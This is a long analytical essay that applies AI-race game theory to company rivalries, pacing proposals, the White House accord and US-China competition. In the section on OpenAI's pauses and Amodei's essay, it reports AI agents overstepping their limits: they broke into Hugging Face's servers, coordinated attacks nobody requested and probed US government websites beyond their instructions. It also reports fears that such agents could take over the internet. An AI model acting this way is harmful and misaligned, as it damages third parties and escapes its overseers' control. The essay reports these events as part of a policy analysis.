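A company's enmity depends on whose losses count. Suppose a rival builds the first powerful AI and it works safely. A shareholder in the losing company might lose 90% of an investment that a disaster would have wiped out, which is an enmity of 0.9. An executive at the same company, who would die in the disaster, might think life after the rival's win 90% as good as life after their own, which is an enmity of 0.1. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, the original formulas give a 63% risk of disaster at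 the shareholder's enmity and about 10% at the executive's.

Distrust of a rival's safety work is different from enmity, which concerns only a rival's *safe* success. A company that thinks its rival will cause a disaster may have no enmity at all. It may still hurry, as in Tan's model, where a player that believes it is the more careful one has more reason to launch first. A company may also fear what a rival would do with a powerful AI that worked perfectly. That fear is enmity, and the level of enmity can be close to 1.

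### Three companies that began with distrust

OpenAI began partly out of fear of Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. A few months later Musk told colleagues that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be "really bad news", because he thought the lab wanted one mind to rule the world. He was worried about who would hold power, which puts his enmity near the top of the scale.

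Two of OpenAI's other founders soon had the same fear about Musk. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that they shared his worry about an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could make Musk himself a dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

Anthropic came out of a second split, when Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and then asked Amodei about merging the two companies, but he declined. This was the closest two leading developers have come to a merger, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend above everything else.

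Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. OpenAI countersued and said he was trying to slow down a competitor. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion offer for control of OpenAI, which its board refused. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the judge dismissed his claims.

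Enmity and the number of teams are separate inputs in the original model, but in the AI industry enmity helped to create the teams. OpenAI exists partly because its founders feared Google, Anthropic because its founders lost confidence in OpenAI's direction, and xAI at least partly because Musk fell out with OpenAI. This makes hostility more dangerous than it is in the model. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50%. If the quarrels also increase the number of teams to five, the risk is 80%.

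### What the companies share

Some companies would profit from a rival's success. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

A 14% stake changes the incentives only a little. If losing would otherwise be worth nothing to a company, owning that share of the winner reduces its enmity from 1 to 0.86. If both teams in a two-team race had such a stake in each other, with µ = 1 and no information, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to about 42%. The investments also mostly link AI developers with big technology companies, so they give OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to want each other to succeed.

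OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless cooperated on safety, at least for models already on sale. In the summer of 2025 each tested the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and in August they published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Also in August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety tests.

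Researchers also move between the companies. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic, and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. A researcher with former colleagues at every rival probably minds those rivals' success less than a shareholder does.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. In the model's terms, keeping this promise would reduce OpenAI's enmity toward that rival to zero and leave one fewer team in the race.

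OpenAI has never acted on its pledge to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. One could argue that Anthropic qualified in November 2026, when it had a slightly better safety grade than OpenAI and was three points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. But OpenAI could fairly reply that a lead of a few weeks hardly proves that Anthropic will build AGI first.

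The promise also became harder to keep. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders in 2018. Its investors now own stakes in a business worth more than a trillion dollars and would lose heavily if it stopped competing. Altman's new list of five principles for the company, published in April 2026, did not include the promise.

### Six attempts to slow down

People in the industry have tried several times since 2023 to escape the race they describe. The only limits on speed that took effect were ones a company imposed on itself and could lift.

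| Attempt | What it asked for or promised | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | Proposed, but no company adopted it |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | None |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | No further training of some models until safeguards improved | Real but temporary |
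| Amodei's first essay, 12 September 2026 | Outside evaluators at once, coordination later | Proposed for the later steps |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Safety controls and audits | None |
| Essays by Amodei and by OpenAI's leaders, 30 November 2026 | New laws, a limit on how capable AI becomes, and a delay at Anthropic | Real at Anthropic, proposed for everyone else |

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all laboratories to pause, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The letter gave no laboratory any assurance that the others would stop, and a team in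 the two-team race would need that assurance before slowing down.

By July 2026 much of the pressure came from inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

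This is a modest request, since someone can want a way to slow down without wanting to use it yet. Schulman gave the best argument for signing anyway. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and he wanted laboratories to start designing it voluntarily before the government got involved. When the risk of disaster is moderate, a team in the two-team race should be careful only if it is confident that its rival will be. A public list of names can raise that confidence, though signing doesn't commit anyone to be careful.

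### When OpenAI stopped some of its training

OpenAI slowed down only after its own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the same day that the pause covered only some training. The Associated Press later placed this first pause in July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The pause may have begun before the public heard of it, but 18 August is the firmest date for the news.

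A second pause followed on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It later said the September pause had set it back competitively.

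These pauses are the clearest sign that a company in a close race will sometimes stop. But OpenAI stopped only after public failures, when lawmakers were already pressing the industry to slow down. It alone decided when to start again, and no rival had promised to wait.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He urged every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

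His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. That step limits what a company can hide but does not limit how fast it develops AI. The second and third steps do limit speed, but they need other people's consent. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

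Altman answered the same day, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Altman added that the shift toward safety would have drawbacks but be worth it, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026). By 15 September he was saying that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026). Musk also responded favourably. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

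The conditional developers in Han and colleagues' simulations behave this way, acting safely as long as their rivals do. OpenAI matched a promise within hours, even though its leaders and Anthropic's had been insulting each other in February. But that promise was the one that would slow development the least, and Hassabis attached a condition that nobody could meet in 2026.

### What the White House accord left out

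The companies' next joint commitment came through President Trump. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president, Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

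Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies are accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products meant to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant.

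In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tested the accord against his model and concluded that the accord would not slow the race. It audits safety but lets each laboratory decide how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early still improves a laboratory's chance of the prize by the same amount, so the laboratory makes the same choice as before.

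Audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. In Gan's baseline, each of three laboratories devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If audits raised that share to 25%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%, because the laboratories would find speed less dangerous and raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from customers. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Turning the accord's four layers into law would not stop the laboratories from speeding up, because the law would still not regulate speed.

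Gan expects a voluntary promise about speed to fail as well, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. This part of his verdict is weaker, because the laboratories in his model choose one level of research for the whole period and can't respond to one another. None of them can hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. Fudenberg and Koh allow such responses and find that pacing can hold when the danger is high enough. An outside auditor who could spot cheating quickly would help, even under an accord that never mentions speed. But the accord doesn't require companies to show one another their audits, so it may not help in this way.

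### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei made his proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wants American law to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on new capabilities to alignment and other projects. The company also postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances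 the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow a particular incident. Amodei stressed this and called the six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

By Gan's figures, if all three laboratories took six weeks longer over the takeoff, the risk would fall from 75% to about 72%. If only one did and the others kept their pace, it would fall to about 74%. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. If it is worth less, they speed up. Gan calculates that a common rule delaying everyone by up to a year could bring the risk down to 47%.

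Critics focused on the 14-day waiting period. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85 kilometres an hour and says that the car needs to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waiting periods would add 12 weeks. Parekh notes that the period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law.

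The comparison with 60 to 90 days has a reasonable answer. A company loses ground to its rivals if it waits alone but not if a law makes them all wait, so in a race it should offer a shorter wait on its own than it would accept for everyone. This doesn't address Häggström's main objection that even the longer period might be too short.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, again replied within hours. They proposed a moving limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grows. Each time a company's models crossed a threshold, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They argued that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. They did not say who would enforce the limit.

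### Would an agreement be legal?

Courts usually suspect a cartel when competitors agree to make less of something. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had already asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies coordinate.

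To slow down safely, each company needs to know that the others will too, but the plaintiffs in the suit are using the companies' statements that they will slow down as evidence of an agreement. In the companies' favour, American antitrust law forbids agreements, and companies that independently decide to slow down have not necessarily made one. So far they have announced different measures on different dates.

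A real agreement on speed would need a better defence. Gan points out that American competition authorities judge some joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks one can separate standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. A common rule might leave more computing power for customers, though they would wait longer for better models. But he concedes that his model doesn't prove an exemption from competition law would be harmless. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement among themselves.

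### Do the leaders want to protect their lead?

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology companies' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to Amodei proposing the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that everyone slow down. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

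Amodei's own argument gives him some support. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve their current ranking, and expensive tests and audits would burden a start-up more than a company worth a trillion dollars.

Whether a rule protects the leader depends largely on the type of rule. A limit on how capable models may become protects a lead poorly, because it holds back the leader first and lets followers catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the leader has to give up its lead before both firms settle into a safe pace. Anthropic's six-week delay puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei also wants government agencies or evaluators they license to do the testing, wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes any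 weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted shelter from competition would be unlikely to ask for all of that. Karpf's question about who decides is still a good one, and it is a reason to prefer legislation to accords.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. He argues that rivals copy its speed as well, and Amodei himself admits that a company can set an example from second place. If the safety practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting rivals to copy them isn't worth the added speed.

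### Could anyone check?

A limit on AI's capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the problems with this measure. Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses abilities that come from longer reasoning. Outsiders also cannot reproduce OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking his staff through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that the frontier developers will find it difficult to all agree.

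The companies' answer is embedded evaluators, who can see the work as it happens. These evaluators could fairly easily tell whether a company has started a huge training run before January. It would be harder to tell whether it has used a new model for capability research within 14 days, because much ordinary programming could count as such research and Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier". Evaluators also can't check a company that hasn't let them in.

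### Did the models expect this?

Race models predict that rivals will publicly ask for limits on themselves, so such requests are not evidence against the models. In the two-team race, both teams end up hasty although both would do better if both were careful, so each would gladly accept a rule that bound them both. This is true even of teams that hate each other. With an enmity of 1 and a 20% risk of disaster, each would get 0.50 if both were careful and 0.40 if both were hasty. A call for mutual limits is therefore almost no evidence of how hostile a company is.

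Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the models. In the original model and in Gan's, a team in equilibrium has already chosen the speed that suits it best and gains nothing by slowing further alone. Anthropic may have delayed because the danger has grown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down on its own once the danger is high enough, and Amodei says his estimate of the danger rose over the summer.

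Another explanation is that restraint harms a company less than it does in the models. Amodei says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is thin evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise would be surprising if investors thought Anthropic was falling behind in a race that only one company can win.

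We cannot judge the prediction that more enmity brings more danger. Musk and xAI fit it, because their quarrel is the bitterest in the industry and xAI has one of the worst safety grades. But xAI also started late and was in a hurry, which could by itself explain the grade. OpenAI and Anthropic fit it poorly, because they are close rivals with a history of personal conflict, yet they have tested each other's models and matched each other's promises. Nobody has measured how bad any of these companies would consider a rival's safe success compared with a disaster.

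### Did development slow down?

By early December 2026, AI development as a whole had shown no sign of slowing. A few weeks before Amodei's second essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November, two months after their leaders began to discuss pacing. OpenAI's pauses probably delayed some of its work, but it was selling a new leading model within eight weeks of the second pause.

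Anthropic's delay applies to a model whose training had not begun, so any gap in releases would not appear until 2027. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, but none of his competitors has promised to wait.

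## Does the rivalry between the United States and China fit the models?

Shulman and Armstrong were thinking mainly of states when they described the race in 2011, so the rivalry between the United States and China should suit the model better than competition between chatbot companies does. If the model fits, each government will relax safety rules, or refuse to adopt them, for fear that the other will win. This pressure should be strongest when the race is close and each government thinks it would be very bad for the other to win. But the model assumes that both sides want the same prize and that only one can have it, and people who study the rivalry disagree about whether that is true.

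### Are they racing for the same prize?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon after, and he thought the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. He also thought that racing could improve safety, because a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to make its AI safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

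This is close to the original model's result for public information, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that much else has to go right: the United States has to win, China must not attack before it does, and the American government has to care about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about safety.

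According to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country with the second-largest ecosystem could still do well, whereas the loser in the race Aschenbrenner describes would be at the winner's mercy.

Chinese policy has more in common with the action plan than with Aschenbrenner's view. The government's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to apply AI across the economy, with a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. China is also competing with other countries, having aimed since 2017 to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some Chinese companies have grander aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has named superintelligence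 as the eventual goal. But Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that there is nothing to win. New weapons have usually given a temporary advantage before other countries copied them. A country could make such an advantage permanent only by conquering its rival or crippling the rival's research, and most people don't mean that by winning a race. In business, customers switch easily between AI models, so being first does not secure a market.

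Their most interesting argument is that the leader's progress helps its rivals advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that letting a model reason for longer before it answers works well, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. In the original race-to-the-precipice model, by contrast, one team's capability has no effect on another's.

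Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. Arbel and Tokson also accept that self-improving AI could in principle produce a lasting lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up.

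That last point has become more important since they wrote it in May 2026, given the acceleration Amodei described in September. China's lag in months was still no greater in December 2026 than in early 2025. But if progress has become twice as fast, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before.

Sytsma's model for RAND, in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), tracks the gaps between a leading and a lagging economy in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. He ran it with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, imitation and the slow pace of investment closed the gap, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

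In Sytsma's model, a country can become dominant even without AI that improves itself, because wide use of AI can generate data that improves the technology or profits that pay for more hardware. China's emphasis on applying AI could therefore be another route to dominance. But the model assumes that AI stays under control, so it can't be used to judge whether dominance would be worth the risk of losing control.

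Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could discourage careful thought about safety and frighten others into racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him approvingly and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They add that China may still feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

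### How far behind is China?

Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. The gap is larger for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, estimates the lag in hacking skills for downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese. These figures exclude the stronger models that companies have not released.

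The original model can convert a lead in months into a safety level if we know how long complete precautions would delay a developer. In the model, complete precautions lower a team's score by one point. If they would delay a real developer by a year, the lower end of the extra time Amodei has asked for, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.25 points. With an enmity of 0.5 and public information, the leader's safety level is then 0.25/0.5, or half of complete precautions.

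However, the United States has several competing companies, and the leading ones are sometimes only a week apart. Only the nearest rival matters in the public-information version of the model, so the same calculation with a one-week lead gives a safety level of about 0.04. An American company that slowed down alone would lose its lead to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up.

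China matters much more if all the American companies slow down together. Chinese companies are three months behind, so if they kept up their pace, the American companies could spend roughly three months on safety before losing the lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so his plan eventually needs China's agreement.

### How much does each side mind the other's success?

Several American officials talk as if their enmity were close to 1. Vice President JD Vance has worried that if America paused, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to stating the model's central trade-off as policy when he wrote, in orders to bring AI into military systems, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote both men, along with the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that falling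 behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

A government doesn't need to be extremely hostile to take a large risk, though. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. In the model, a team prefers a risky win to a rival's safe one whenever the risk is smaller than its enmity, so an enmity just above 0.2 is enough for it to accept a 20% risk. An official who really believed that defeat meant enslavement would accept almost any risk.

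President Trump's behaviour is hard to place on this scale. He says that "whoever wins AI, wins", yet he calls President Xi Jinping a friend and met him three times in 2026. His government has also sold China some of the chips it needs to compete.

Chinese officials sound calmer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in November Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is weak evidence of low enmity, because a country that is behind benefits when the one ahead slows down. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators suspect Washington sought talks on AI because it feared losing its lead.

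### What does each side know about the other?

Each side can study the other's released models closely. Most of the leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, often with a paper on how they trained them. American companies reveal much less about their methods, but Chinese developers can learn a lot by querying American models.

Each government knows far less about what the other country has not released, including military systems. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles, so the two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Even the number of chips is uncertain. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Emery-Xu and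 colleagues' example of the imaginary missile gap shows how much misjudging a rival's capabilities can matter.

### What happened when DeepSeek turned out to be close?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then and a sign that many people had thought China was further behind.

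In the original model, a leader that learns its rival is close takes fewer precautions. There is no good evidence that any American company cut a safety test because of DeepSeek. The most direct sign of a reaction was Altman's statement that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The company released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said ten days before the crash that the model was finished and would be out in a couple of weeks, so R1 can't have changed the date by much. The insiders who described rushed tests of o3 that April named competitors other than DeepSeek.

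Companies also responded in ways the model leaves out. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, which supports Arbel and Tokson's point that knowledge leaks in both directions. Amodei argued that R1 made it more important to keep advanced chips out of China.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two weeks after the crash, Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States refused to. The timing fits the prediction, but the policy predates the news about R1. Trump had repealed Biden's main AI safety order on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the crash.

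R1 is also an imperfect test because it changed two beliefs at once. It showed that China was close behind the United States, and it suggested that good models were cheaper to build than people had assumed. Investors who sold Nvidia shares were worried mostly about the lower cost.

### Did the United States loosen its rules because of China?

The order Trump repealed, which President Biden had issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, among other things. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The party did not mention China in that complaint. Three days after the repeal, Trump made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy.

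Later decisions refer to the race more directly.

| Decision | Outcome | Was the race a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Reporting duties ended | Hardly; the main complaints were about innovation and ideology |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 | Yes, supporters in the industry named China |
| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Set up a task force to challenge them in court | Yes, it refers to a "race with adversaries" |
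| Calls to slow AI down, September 2026 | Trump refused | Yes, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China |

Arbel and Tokson collected some arguments for the ban on state laws. One lobbyist said that different rules in each state would slow America in its race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Technology companies had other reasons to dislike state laws, which are expensive to follow, so China may have been a convenient argument. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat to get policies they wanted.

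The argument did not always work. Almost every senator voted against the ban on state laws, and California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. But the race has clearly affected what Washington is willing to consider. When Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's news feature *Pacing the Frontier*.

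The model's prediction therefore held partly in the United States. The rivalry played little visible role in the largest single loosening of federal rules, but a much clearer role in the refusal to adopt new ones.

### What happened to China's rules?

China has regulated chatbots more strictly than the United States for most of this period. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment to offer the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In September 2025 the government began requiring labels on AI-generated content, and that December it proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require, among other things, help from a human when a user talks about suicide. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI's risks.

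China also relaxed some of its plans for regulating AI. A draft of the 2023 rules would have required everything a chatbot produced to be true and accurate. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted AI that a company does not offer to the public. The government also left a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after listing one in the two previous years. Both decisions helped developers, and Beijing was eager to support its AI industry, but this is not evidence that it acted out of fear of losing to the United States.

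On the whole, China added rules while it was behind. This counts against the idea that the follower takes the most risks, at least for governments. But most of the rules govern what chatbots tell the public, which the Communist Party would want to control even if no other country had AI. They probably do little to prevent the disaster in the race models. China's main official document on that kind of risk is a safety framework revised in September 2025. It discusses loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

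The Chinese companies' own precautions look weaker, judging by their low grades from the Future of Life Institute. China therefore has fairly strict rules on content but companies that do little about catastrophic risk, and a single safety level can't describe both.

### Does it help to hold a rival back?

Teams in the 2013 model can gain an advantage only by taking fewer precautions. Countries can also slow their rivals down. The United States has tried to slow China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to the country, though it has changed its policy several times.

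| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the most advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China |
| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions |
| November 2026 | Restricts sales to foreign data centres that could serve Chinese companies |

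The November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits by using chips in other countries. Johnson reports that it also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the department announced the rule three days before Trump met Xi, while the administration was divided over chip sales.

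Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. A government that thought the first superintelligence would decide the rivalry would not sell its rival the chips to build it. The administration's defenders have argued that sales keep China dependent on American technology, which makes sense if the contest is over who has the largest ecosystem. Chinese officials in turn discouraged companies from buying the H20, which would be odd in a race to superintelligence but is reasonable for a country that wants its own chip industry.

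In principle, holding a rival back could make the race safer by widening the gap. If controls doubled the gap in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.5 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could take complete precautions. But if the controls also raised enmity to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5. Controls help only if they increase the gap proportionally more than they increase enmity and the leader spends the extra time on safety.

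The gain could also be temporary. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect that tighter limits will make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Stafford and colleagues found that if enmity is high, a capable follower is more dangerous when it is behind than when it is level with the leader.

The United States has also tried to stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic had already described campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

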